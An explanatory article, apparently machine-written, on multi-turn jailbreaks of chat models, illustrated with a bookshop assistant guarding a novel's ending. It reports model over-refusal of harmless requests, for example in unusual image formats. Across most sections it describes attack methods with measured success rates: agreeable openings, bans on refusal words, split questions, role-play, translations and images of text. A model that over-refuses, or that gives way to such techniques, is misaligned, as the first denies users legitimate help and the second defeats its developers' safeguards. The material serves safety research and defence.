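# Multi-turn jailbreaks: attacks that exploit instruction conflicts and the gap between training and deployment

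## How chat models are trained to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

A multi-turn jailbreak is a conversation in which a user leads a language model, over several messages, to produce something its safety training should have made it refuse. Language models are programs that continue text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to answer in conversation and decline certain requests. Ways around those refusals began spreading on social media when ChatGPT was first released. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed the two explanations still usually given: developers train a single model towards aims that can conflict, and safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can handle.

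Suppose an online bookshop has instructed its chat assistant never to reveal how a certain mystery novel ends. A customer opens a chat by asking who the murderer is, and the assistant refuses and offers to describe the opening chapters instead. That exchange is one turn, meaning one user message and the model's reply.

Another customer has no interest in the ending, and her four-turn conversation contains nothing to refuse. She asks for a mystery set by the sea, and the assistant suggests the same novel. She then asks whether it would suit a fourteen-year-old, how long it is, and whether the shop has it in paperback.

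The novel's ending represents material that could do real damage. The comparison is imperfect because the bookshop's rule comes from an instruction the shop wrote, whereas a chat model's refusal to help with malware comes mostly from training. The example treats the shop's rule as if it also came from training.

### The transcript

The model keeps nothing between replies. When the second customer asks whether the shop has "it" in paperback, the model can work out what "it" means only because it receives the whole conversation again. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface through which developers reach Claude is stateless by default, so the developer's software sends the full conversation history with every request, including the model's own earlier replies. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes OpenAI's models the same way. OpenAI can also store a conversation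 on its own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but it still bills every earlier token (a word or fragment of a word) as fresh input at each turn. The only hard limit is the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a single request can hold.

Before the model runs, software joins the conversation into one long sequence, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, describes. Each message has a role, which is "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person typing, or "assistant" for the model. The software puts markers around each message to show its role and adds a final marker that opens the assistant's next reply. The model continues the sequence as it would any other text. At the bookshop customer's fourth turn, the sequence holds the shop's system prompt, four user messages and three replies.

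Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for testing multi-turn attacks, put this in a short formula:

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

At turn t, the model M produces a reply r from the new message q and the history H of all earlier messages and replies. Both q and r then become part of H for the next turn.

A model's own replies therefore become part of its input. Suppose the bookshop's assistant mistakenly hints at turn two that the lighthouse keeper is not who he seems. At turn three, the model has to continue a text that includes this hint, and nothing in the text marks it as a mistake. The customer can then build on the hint, which would be impossible in a single message because the model would not have replied yet.

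### From raw text to refusals

Most companies disclose little about how they train their models, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two shorter stages follow, the first on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the second on long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions.

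Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, set the pattern, which has three steps. First, the model learns from example answers to requests (supervised fine-tuning, often called instruction tuning). Second, a separate reward model learns from human preferences between answers to score new ones. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to earn higher scores. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The Olmo team keeps the first step but replaces the second with direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The team finishes with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program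 can check.

Post-training takes much less time than pretraining. For the largest Olmo 3 model, the pretraining stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Safety examples are a modest part of post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the Olmo recipe, with 2.1 million examples in the fine-tuning stage and 150,000 pairs in the preference stage. One safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs, while a single collection of ordinary chats supplies more than 300,000 examples.

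Developers long trained chat models to either comply fully with a request or refuse it outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this and why it changed course. In the fine-tuning stage, trainers first attach the company's written safety policy to a sensitive request, and a reasoning model works through the policy and writes an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, discards unsafe answers. The trainers then remove the policy from the request but keep the reasoning and the answer, so that the model being trained learns to apply rules it is no longer shown. Reinforcement learning follows, and under the older method the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

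The weakness was that the model learned to judge how a request sounded. Yuan and colleagues show o3, an OpenAI model trained in the older way, giving a full answer to a neutrally worded technical question and refusing a more suspicious wording of it, although both asked for the same information. For GPT-5 OpenAI moved the reward from the request to the reply:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors run from 0 to 1. In the bookshop example, with invented scores, a reply that gives away the ending scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 even if the customer is pleased. A bare "no" scores 1 for safety but perhaps only 0.2 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.2. A reply that talks usefully about the opening chapters without revealing the ending might get 0.7. In OpenAI's controlled tests, on a sample of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the new method made replies safer when a request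 could have a good or bad purpose, and did about as well as the old one on plainly malicious requests. It also made refusing harder to distinguish from complying, because the reply with the highest reward for a risky request is now often a partial answer.

Refusals come partly from pretraining. According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), base models do not refuse harmful requests, but an internal pattern that drives refusals in the finished chat model already appears in the base model when it processes harmful text. Safety training seems to reuse a distinction the base model already makes. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that three base models refused some harmful requests before any safety training: Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. Switching off a selected set of components, less than 1% of each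 model, brought all three rates to zero. This second result needs some caution, because the search procedure chose those components partly by how much the model complied without them, and separate searches on one model found sets that overlapped by only about a quarter. The original refusal rates do not depend on the search. It is unclear why the two papers disagree about whether base models refuse, though differences in the models or the prompting could explain it.

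Some researchers now deliberately include refusals in pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) took web pages that a classifier had rated as seriously harmful and rewrote them as dialogues in which an assistant refuses and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) used a related method and reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against a base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a variant, without any fine-tuning.

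Instruction tuning does not guarantee refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a widely used model, complied with roughly 70% of the requests in a benchmark of clearly harmful ones. The companies behind such models do not publish their safety data, so outsiders can measure how models differ but can rarely determine why.

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when they don't know the ending of a novel and should say so. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes these knowledge refusals from safety refusals, which developers usually teach at other stages and with other data. Training a model on both can cause interference. Models that learned safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second lost much of their general ability, while the opposite order preserved it. A jailbreak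 defeats only safety refusals, because a model cannot reveal information it never learned.

### Filters and monitors

Many companies surround the model with separate programs that inspect its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers for several Claude models that can stop a request before the reply begins or partway through it. The developer's software receives a label marking the refusal and, usually, the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in those areas can also trigger the classifiers.

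A developer can have the system automatically pass a blocked request to another Claude model. Later turns of that conversation may then go straight to the second model for about an hour. One conversation can therefore contain replies from two models, and a person reading it in a chat window may not know whether a refusal came from a model's training or from a classifier. Results from commercial products and downloaded models are not directly comparable, partly because tests of a product measure the whole system, including classifiers and any second model, while tests of a downloaded model usually measure the model alone.

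*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, distinguishes monitors from judges. A monitor is a safety mechanism that runs in the live product and can intervene. A judge is the person or model that decides whether an attack worked in a test. Researchers use these decisions to compute the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds. Monitors also differ in observation scope, which is how much they can inspect. Some can inspect one turn, others one conversation or several linked conversations. In the bookshop example, a monitor limited to one turn would see only a question about a paperback at the fourth turn, without the turns that led up to it.

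### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Wei and colleagues use the word slightly differently, for the attempt, whether or not it works. They score an attempt as a success for the attacker if the model gives an on-topic answer to the forbidden request, as a success for the model if it refuses, and as unclear otherwise. They do not grade the answer for accuracy, so the attempt would still count as a success for the attacker if the bookshop assistant gave in and named the wrong murderer.

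A jailbreak is different from an ordinary mistake. An assistant that gives the wrong page count has failed at a task it was trying to do, whereas a jailbreak draws out an ability that the model has and that its developers want it to withhold. Wei and colleagues use this distinction to separate jailbreaks from much of the older research on adversarial inputs, which looks for inputs that make a system err. A safety failure can also happen without an attack, for example if the shop's assistant spoils the plot while answering an innocent question about the novel's themes.

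Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model reads while working for somebody else. A publisher might hide a line in its web page telling AI systems to recommend only its books. If a bookshop's chatbot reads the page and follows that instruction, the customer using the chatbot is one of the people harmed, whereas in a jailbreak the person in the conversation is normally the attacker. The categories can overlap, since planted text can also push a model into producing forbidden material. Li and colleagues included studies of prompt injection in their survey only if the researchers had tested for that outcome.

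### Multi-turn attacks and the usual threat model

Li and colleagues count an attack as multi-turn if the attacker sends at least two messages and the target model (the model under attack) actually replies to them, or if the attacker coordinates several lines of conversation towards one forbidden result. This definition excludes a single message containing an invented dialogue, however long, because the target model wrote none of it. It also excludes attacks in which the attacker prepares everything beforehand and sends one finished request. Their search found 60 papers and other records, of which 45 described attack methods that met the definition.

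The bookshop's second customer has a conversation that resembles a multi-turn jailbreak, but without an attacker's intent. An attacker could hold an equally long conversation, with messages that each look just as ordinary, while aiming for that ending from the start and choosing each message based on the last reply.

A threat model describes what an attacker can see and do. In the usual one, which Zhang and colleagues adopt, the attacker can only send and read text, with no access to the model's parameters, its internal states, the numerical scores behind its choice of words, the safety classifiers or the system prompt. Researchers call this black-box access. Li and colleagues also include some methods that use internal signals, but leave out any attack that alters the model, its safety training data or the systems it runs on. The attacker may be a person, a fixed script or an attacker model,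 which is a language model that writes the user's side of the conversation. The budget is the number of turns, retries and fresh starts the attacker may use for each request.

Wei and colleagues add that the attacker cannot change the system prompt or edit the message history. That is true of a customer typing into the bookshop's chat window, but not of a developer with direct access to the model, because Anthropic's interface accepts earlier "assistant" messages even if the developer wrote them. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that end with an unfinished assistant reply for the model to complete, but they still accept invented replies earlier in the history. An attacker who can supply those replies does not need to get the model to write them.

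## Conflicts between instructions

An instruction conflict occurs when a model cannot satisfy all the instructions and trained aims that apply to it. The bookshop assistant faces one whenever a customer asks who the murderer is, because answering breaks the shop's rule.

Some conflicts come from training. Developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, but sometimes it can't do both. Wei and colleagues call such aims competing objectives. Other conflicts arise between sources of different rank, as when the shop's system prompt forbids spoilers and a customer asks for one. A person's later message can also conflict with an earlier one. A customer who asked for one-sentence answers may ask for a full page two turns later, and the assistant has to work out whether the earlier request still holds.

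A single multi-turn attack can involve all of these conflicts, but they are worth separating because some are harder to resolve through training. A developer can train a model to put the shop's instructions above the customer's, or a new message above an old one. It is much harder to set a fixed order between helpfulness and refusal, because the right balance changes with the request.

### The competing-objectives argument

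Wei and colleagues start from what each stage of training rewards. Pretraining rewards likely continuations of text, instruction tuning rewards doing what the user asks, and safety training rewards declining harmful requests. In most conversations these aims are compatible. When they conflict, the reply depends on which training had the stronger effect. An attacker can therefore look for a wording that makes refusal score poorly by the standards of pretraining and instruction tuning. If those two outweigh safety training, the model answers.

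In one of their two main examples, the attacker asks the model to begin its reply with an agreeable sentence and then deal with the forbidden request. The model writes the sentence because it looks harmless, and instruction tuning discourages refusing harmless instructions. In ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so pretraining makes the model more likely to continue with an answer. In the other example, the attacker sets style rules that exclude the words usually used to refuse. Instruction tuning steers the model away from those words, which makes it more likely to start answering. Once it has started, pretraining again makes it more likely to continue.

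Wei and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all released in March and April 2023. They took 32 harmful requests from the companies' own red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model, and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered one of the 32 when asked plainly, seven when told to begin with an agreeable opening, and two when the opening was a neutral greeting. It answered eight under the style rules and none under reversed rules, which invited the model to apologise. Claude v1.3 answered none of the requests when told to use the agreeable opening, but five under the style rules.

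The neutral greeting and the reversed rules are the best evidence for the argument, because they keep the form of the attack and change only the part that is supposed to cause the conflict. The numbers are small, though, and the gap between the agreeable opening and the greeting rests on five requests. Wei and colleagues also had no access to either company's training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

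The researchers got their highest success rates by combining methods. One combination worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude v1.3, and on each of the three models, at least one of 28 methods worked for every request. On a further 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, at least one of the three best methods worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude v1.3. The strongest combinations also disguised the request, which exploits mismatched generalization, the failure of refusals to carry over to unfamiliar inputs. The figures therefore show how vulnerable the models of 2023 were, but not how much of that vulnerability came from competing objectives.

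Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the set, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It also refused a harmless request that they presented in the same way. Training had resolved this conflict in favour of refusal, which made the model somewhat less helpful, and other methods of attack still worked.

Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve the problem. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning, it supplemented the reward from human preferences with a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model and a term for still predicting pretraining text well. The model had to balance safety against these terms even during safety training. OpenAI's newer practice of multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score changes part of this, but a borderline answer can still gain more from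 extra helpfulness than it loses in safety, and the model still keeps habits from pretraining.

### What several turns add

The 2023 experiments left multi-turn attacks as an open question. In *Speak Out of Turn*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024) split each harmful question into milder ones, asked them one at a time, and then asked the model to combine the answers. Developers train models to keep following instructions from one turn to the next, even when the subject changes. Zhou and colleagues argue that in a long conversation this form of helpfulness competes with refusal, and that the attacker no longer needs to demand that the model begin its reply agreeably.

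They tested the method on 520 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. It rated 39% of the conversations with GPT-4 as harmful, and 81% of those with Google's Gemini Pro. When they put the milder questions into a single message, the figures fell to 10% and 22%. Asking the original question directly produced almost no harmful responses from either model.

Spreading the questions over several turns clearly mattered in this test, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. Zhou and colleagues couldn't stop instructions from carrying over between turns while keeping everything else the same. They also blame mismatched generalization, because the safety training of the time included few conversations like these. The size of the effect is uncertain too. Llama Guard, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, flagged only 9% and 20% of the conversations that GPT-4 had rated at 39% and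 81%.

In the bookshop, the pressure could build up over several turns. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to play the host of a book club whose members have all finished the novel. No rule forbids this, so the assistant agrees. The customer asks the host to compare the suspects, and it does so without giving anything away. She then asks which member's theory was right.

The assistant now has several reasons to answer. The user has just asked it to, and the instruction to play the host still applies. It has also accepted the premise that everyone already knows the ending, so the shop's rule seems to protect nobody. Its earlier replies in the transcript are written in the voice of a host who discusses the plot freely, so the likeliest continuation is another reply in that voice, and a refusal would break the role. The only reason to refuse is the shop's rule, which is no stronger than it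 was at the first turn.

This resembles the agreeable opening from 2023, except that the attacker doesn't have to dictate the agreeable text, because the assistant has already written it in reply to requests that gave it no reason to refuse. It is harder to say how much each of these pressures contributes. When Zhou and colleagues added a role to the last message of their hand-written conversations, the share that GPT-4 rated as harmful rose by only two to four percentage points. We can infer little from this about the effect of a role the model has already played for several turns.

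*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, states the usual convention that when two instructions of equal authority conflict, the later one replaces the earlier. If a customer says "no spoilers, please" and then changes her mind, the assistant should follow her newer message. But her messages should not override the shop's rule, however many she sends. The model therefore has to keep track of who gave each instruction, so that it prefers the newer one only when both have equal authority.

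Models can also become less reliable at following an instruction over a long conversation, even if nobody contradicts it. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) simulated long conversations in which the user set one or more conditions for the model's answers. Accuracy in following a single condition dropped by more than 11% as the conversation grew, and by more than 40% when there were several conditions at once.

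### A trained order of priority

The obvious remedy is to teach the model whose instructions take priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, where a program may do anything. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different levels of privilege. The paper proposes doing the same for the instructions a language model receives, so that the model follows the more privileged one when two conflict.

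The original order ranked the system message above the user, and the user above the output of tools such as a web search. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 was trained to follow this order using artificial examples of conflicting instructions, first through supervised fine-tuning and then through reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI has since added a level for application developers between the system message and the user.

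Guo and colleagues define the order exactly. Start with the set B₀ of all possible replies, and go through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest. Each source i allows some set of replies Cᵢ. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if the two sets have at least one reply in common

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if they have none

In the bookshop example, the assistant first rules out every reply that reveals the ending, because the system prompt forbids it. If the customer asks for a summary of the opening in under fifty words, many of the remaining replies would satisfy her, so the assistant should give one of those. If she asks for the murderer's name, none of them would, so the assistant should not fulfil her request. Under this method, the assistant still follows lower-ranking instructions whenever higher-ranking ones allow it.

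An instruction hierarchy also needs to cover the model's own earlier replies. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for whether models follow such a hierarchy, ranks the conversation history below the user's current message and above tool outputs. A model that follows this ranking would obey the shop's rule even when that meant departing from the replies it gave earlier as a book-club host.

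### How well models keep to the order

In early 2025 most models did not reliably follow the system message when the user's instructions conflicted with it. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of incompatible formatting rules, such as a minimum of ten sentences in the system message and a maximum of four from the user. The models followed a single rule 75% to 91% of the time when it was given alone. When the rules conflicted, each model followed the one in the system message in only 10% to 46% of cases on average. The models seldom mentioned the conflict. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama did so most often, in about a fifth of cases.

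Newer models do far better in a single turn. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations, which followed the system message over a conflicting user message 84.6% of the time on average. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1%, while the weakest of the twelve models reported in detail, a version of Qwen 3, scored 60.4%. Restrictions on disclosing information, the category closest to the bookshop's rule, averaged 82.0%. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security. Their tests also differ from those of Geng and colleagues, so the two sets of figures don't give an exact rate of progress.

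The wording of the rule also affected compliance. On the same set of direct requests, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system message also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. A model that reliably prioritized system messages over user messages would comply without this reminder. All these conversations had only one user message, however, so the high scores don't measure whether a model keeps following a rule through a long exchange.

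*IHEval* uses two-turn conversations to separate the effect of an instruction's rank from that of its timing. The system message set a formatting rule, and six models from 2024 followed it 79.6% of the time when nothing in the conversation contradicted it. This fell to 68.9% when the model's previous reply had broken the rule, and to 59.5% when the user's earlier instruction had contradicted it. When the current message contradicted the rule as well, the models followed it only 17.7% of the time. When a user's new instruction contradicted that user's own earlier one, the models followed the new one 84.2% of the time. The models of that period had learned that later messages replace earlier ones, but they applied this to the system message too.

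The drop to 68.9% supports one part of the book-club example, since a single rule-breaking reply made another more likely. But this result concerns formatting, and a model may follow a safety rule more consistently than a rule about sentence length.

Small open models still perform poorly in 2026. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) reports that most of the standard methods in its comparison scored below 15% when the user repeated the conflicting instruction over two turns. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models follow the hierarchy less reliably as conversations grow, but its results are mixed. With conflicting instructions, Qwen3-4B fell from 31.3% in one turn to 23.1% over several, Qwen3-8B barely changed, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 15.1% to 31.2%. One likely reason is that the multi-turn tests, which come from *IHEval*, include cases where only the earlier message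 breaks the rule, and these are easier than cases where the current message does. The number of turns seems to matter less than whether the user is still insisting on the conflicting instruction.

The clearest recent evidence about a commercial model comes from Guo and colleagues, who retrained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on simple rules that a program can check, such as keeping a PIN secret, while an attacker model kept writing new messages designed to make it break them. They then tested the model on multi-turn conversations that people had written to attack earlier OpenAI models. Retraining raised the share of conflicts in which the model put the system message above the user from 84% to 95%, and the share in which it put the developer above the user from 83% to 95%. The share in which it put the system message above the developer stayed at 86%. On the handwritten cases in RealGuardrails, an academic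 test of whether models stick to their system prompts, its score rose from 82% to 89%.

Those conversations were fixed, but real attackers adapt, so OpenAI paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts after each failure. They succeeded on 36% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 12% against the retrained version, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained version (52 on average, compared with 33). A monitor that checked each reply lowered the rate to 7%. Training a model to rank instructions by priority evidently works, but a determined attacker still has a fair chance of success.

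Good results on tests with two levels of authority may not extend to situations with more. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested thirteen models in situations with many levels. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7% right. GPT-5.4 got 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two levels.

### Harmful requests without a rival instruction

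A more basic objection to treating jailbreaks as failures of rank is that a harmful request may involve no clash of rank. If a user asks for something harmful and the system prompt doesn't address the subject, only one instruction applies. In the formula, the system prompt rules out nothing, and the user's request leaves only the replies that comply with it. The hierarchy alone would therefore lead the model to give the harmful answer. If the model refuses, it does so because of its safety training, and the conflict is between competing objectives.

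Guo and colleagues deal with this by writing a safety policy into the system message. A harmful user request then contradicts a higher-ranked instruction, and the model can treat it like any other such conflict. On a set of difficult conversations modelled on real use, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% for the original GPT-5-Mini to 0.7% for the retrained one. The policy text alone was not enough, since the original model was still less safe than the retrained one when given the same policy.

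Even with the hierarchy, the model must still judge whether a request falls under the policy. Suppose the customer asks whether the lighthouse keeper appears in the sequel. This may be an innocent question about another book, or answering it may reveal that he survives and isn't in prison. Once the assistant recognises a conflict, it can follow the higher-ranked instruction, but recognising the conflict takes judgement about the novel. Applying safety policies takes the same kind of judgement, so no simple program could reliably grade jailbreaks, and Guo and colleagues left them out of their training tasks for that reason.

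Violations are harder to recognise over several turns, because each reply can follow a rule while the replies together break it. If the assistant says in three successive replies that the vicar, the doctor and the widow are innocent, it never names the murderer, but a reader who knows there are four suspects can work out who it is. The formula can miss this because it checks one reply at a time. One of OpenAI's tests has the same limitation. The model acts as a tutor who must not give away the answer to a maths problem, and the graders accept hints as long as the final answer is missing. That is sensible for a tutor, but the retrained model's 99% on this test doesn't measure whether a student could assemble the answer from hints.

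An instruction hierarchy also doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the highest-ranked instructions. When Wei and colleagues put a hostile instruction into the system prompt, GPT-4 answered 53% of the harmful requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 88%. A model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would have no reason to refuse more of them, so refusal must depend on something other than the hierarchy.

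Helpfulness and refusal also compete when a model is trained to rank instructions. The model can learn to do well in this training by refusing anything that looks like a secret, so Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that only look forbidden and penalised the model for refusing them. When they left these requests out, the model's average safety score rose slightly, from 95.7% to 97.4%, but its helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

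## The gap between safety training and real conversations

A model can rank its instructions correctly and still give a harmful answer if the conversation is unlike those in which it learned to refuse. Suppose the bookshop used thousands of messages in English to train its assistant not to reveal who the murderer is. The assistant might refuse every request in English but give the name to a customer who asks in Welsh. It learned Welsh in pretraining, but its safety training included no refusals in that language.

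Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities in areas where nobody has taught it to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization.

Pretraining data contain conversations of nearly every kind, including forum arguments about how a novel ends. Safety training uses far fewer conversations, which developers write, collect or generate with particular harms in mind. In deployment, the model receives whatever its users type, such as a chat that runs to forty turns or a question buried in somebody's notes. A training–deployment mismatch is a difference between the conversations used in safety training and those the model receives in deployment.

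Some mismatch is inevitable, and it does no harm if refusals carry over to the new conversations. An assistant that has learned to refuse "who did it?" will usually refuse "tell me the killer's name" as well. Mismatched generalization is the failure in which a model's abilities carry over to a new kind of input but its refusals do not. Let H be the set of harmful inputs, C the inputs the model is capable of answering, and R the inputs on which its refusals hold. The model is vulnerable on the set

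V = (H ∩ C) \ R

which contains the harmful inputs that it can answer and does not refuse. Mismatched generalization accounts for the part of V that safety training failed to reach. Other inputs are in V because a competing aim outweighs a refusal that the model has learned.

The gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers grows as models improve. In the 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand most harmful requests written in a common text encoding, while GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models may become more vulnerable unless safety training expands too. They also argue that safety mechanisms need to be about as capable as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode a request can't flag it.

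### Failures that look alike

In an instruction conflict, the model has learned to refuse the request, but another instruction or aim outweighs the refusal. The customer who writes in Welsh gets the ending just by asking, without setting up a role or dictating how the reply should begin, because the model's tendency to refuse is weak from the start.

A model that can't answer a request can look safe. If the assistant couldn't read Welsh, it would say that it didn't understand, and a careless tester might count this as a refusal. The protection would disappear once a newer model learned the language. Testers therefore need to check separately whether the model understood the request.

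Long inputs also cause errors themselves. A model may overlook a rule at the top of a long transcript as it would any other detail. In the *SEQUOR* tests, models became less accurate at following even harmless conditions over long conversations. A harmless task of the same length can help show whether length explains a failure to refuse. If the model does badly at that task too, length is probably the cause. If it does the task well and only its refusals fail, its refusals have not carried over to long inputs the way its abilities have.

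### What safety data contain

In 2024 Zhou and colleagues claimed that safety fine-tuning data consisted mostly of single exchanges. Preference data and red-team conversations did have several turns, but they usually stayed on one subject, so a conversation that changed subjects before becoming harmful would have been unusual in any of these data. Zhou and colleagues cited papers from 2022 and 2023 for their claim and did not count examples themselves, so it describes an older generation of models.

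Information about newer training data is patchy. The count of safety examples in the open Olmo recipe doesn't show how many turns they have. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company trained ChatGPT to consider warning signs from earlier in a conversation when it answers a later request, but the announcement doesn't describe the training data.

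### The same request in another form

Outsiders can look for a mismatch without seeing the training data by changing the form of a request while keeping its meaning fixed. If the model consistently refuses one version and answers the other, its refusals depend on something besides the meaning.

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025) turns this idea into a definition. A link M pairs each input x with another input M(x) that has the same meaning and is equally harmful. For example, M might pair each English request with its Welsh translation, or each single message with the same text spread over several turns. A model is safe across the link if a safe reply to one input in a pair guarantees a safe reply to the other. The definition requires only consistency, so a model that answered every harmful request would also satisfy it.

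Much of the same team had already run a similar multi-turn test, reported in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024). They disguised harmful requests with substitute words and wrote each one both as a single message and as the same text split across several. They used disguises because undisguised requests hardly ever succeeded in early trials, which would have left nothing to compare. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and labelled 382 cases by hand.

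The attacks worked 21.0% of the time as a single message and 24.1% over several turns. These averages are close, but the two formats often succeeded on different requests. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single message, while GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to the single message. A developer who tested Claude 3 Opus with single messages alone would have missed that 41.7%. However, each prompt ran only once, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

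Gibbs and colleagues also recorded whether the model understood each request. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the single messages and 16.7% of the multi-turn versions, so at least part of its apparent resistance was due to a lack of ability. Claude 3 Opus understood 93.5% and 87.1%. When the researchers counted only requests the model had understood, the average success rates rose to 28.7% for single messages and 36.1% for multi-turn versions. The gap between the formats also widened, because the models' lack of ability had hidden part of it.

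The user's words were the same in both formats, but the multi-turn transcript also included the model's replies to each fragment. In an example from Gibbs and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus repeatedly offers to help with the substitutions before it has seen the request. The last message then follows a series of cooperative replies, which may make a refusal less likely even if the format is familiar. The experiment is good evidence that format matters, but we can't tell from it whether unfamiliarity or conflict is responsible.

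Broomfield and colleagues report the same 21.0% and 24.1%, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the result. They also ran tests in which five of the models had to reply in a cipher, in Welsh or in Tamil, with three runs of each. Spreading the request over several turns raised the success rate in only four of the fifteen comparisons. Their judge counted a failure to decode the request as safe, so lack of ability may again explain some of the lower rates.

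The paper's best evidence for mismatched generalization comes from harmful requests turned into images of text. These attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time when the text was in one image and 28.4% when it was spread over several. The paper also presents a filter that first has the model rewrite the input as a plain English instruction. If the model refuses the rewritten instruction, the user receives that refusal. Otherwise the model answers the original input.

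The filter reduced the success rate from 44% to 6% on the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against GPT-4o. The share of harmless requests that the system refused rose only from 13% to 17%. Nobody had retrained GPT-4o or changed its priorities, so the model must already have been able to refuse most of these requests in a more familiar form. But besides changing the format, the rewriting gathers the scattered pieces and states their purpose openly. Broomfield and colleagues tested the filter on images, and it might work less well on a conversation whose purpose is harder to summarise.

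Models can also refuse harmless requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of those that the researchers presented in these unusual picture formats. The researchers suggest that such inputs may be more common in safety data than in the rest of the training data. If so, the model could have learned to treat the format itself as a warning sign.

### Ordinary questions outside the safety data

Encoded text and pictures of words are unusual enough that a developer might think to add them to the safety data. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* that ordinary questions can fall outside the data too. During pretraining, a model learns which people, books and events are connected with a harmful subject. Safety training teaches it to refuse requests about the subject itself, but may not cover harmless-looking questions about those connections. Ren and colleagues call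 the move from direct requests to these related questions a natural distribution shift.

In the bookshop, a customer might ask which real crime inspired the novel, or which actor was most praised in the film version. Both are normal questions, and refusing them would make the assistant less useful. But the answers could give clues to the ending, because the real crime and the actor's part are both connected to it.

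Ren and colleagues tested the idea with multi-turn attacks on six models, allowing three conversations of up to five questions for each harmful request. As judged by GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded on 77.7% of requests on average. Against a preview of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, they succeeded on 60.0%, while no other method in the comparison exceeded 14.0%. The best earlier multi-turn method averaged 49.3% according to a table in the paper and 45.0% according to its text, both well below the new method's average.

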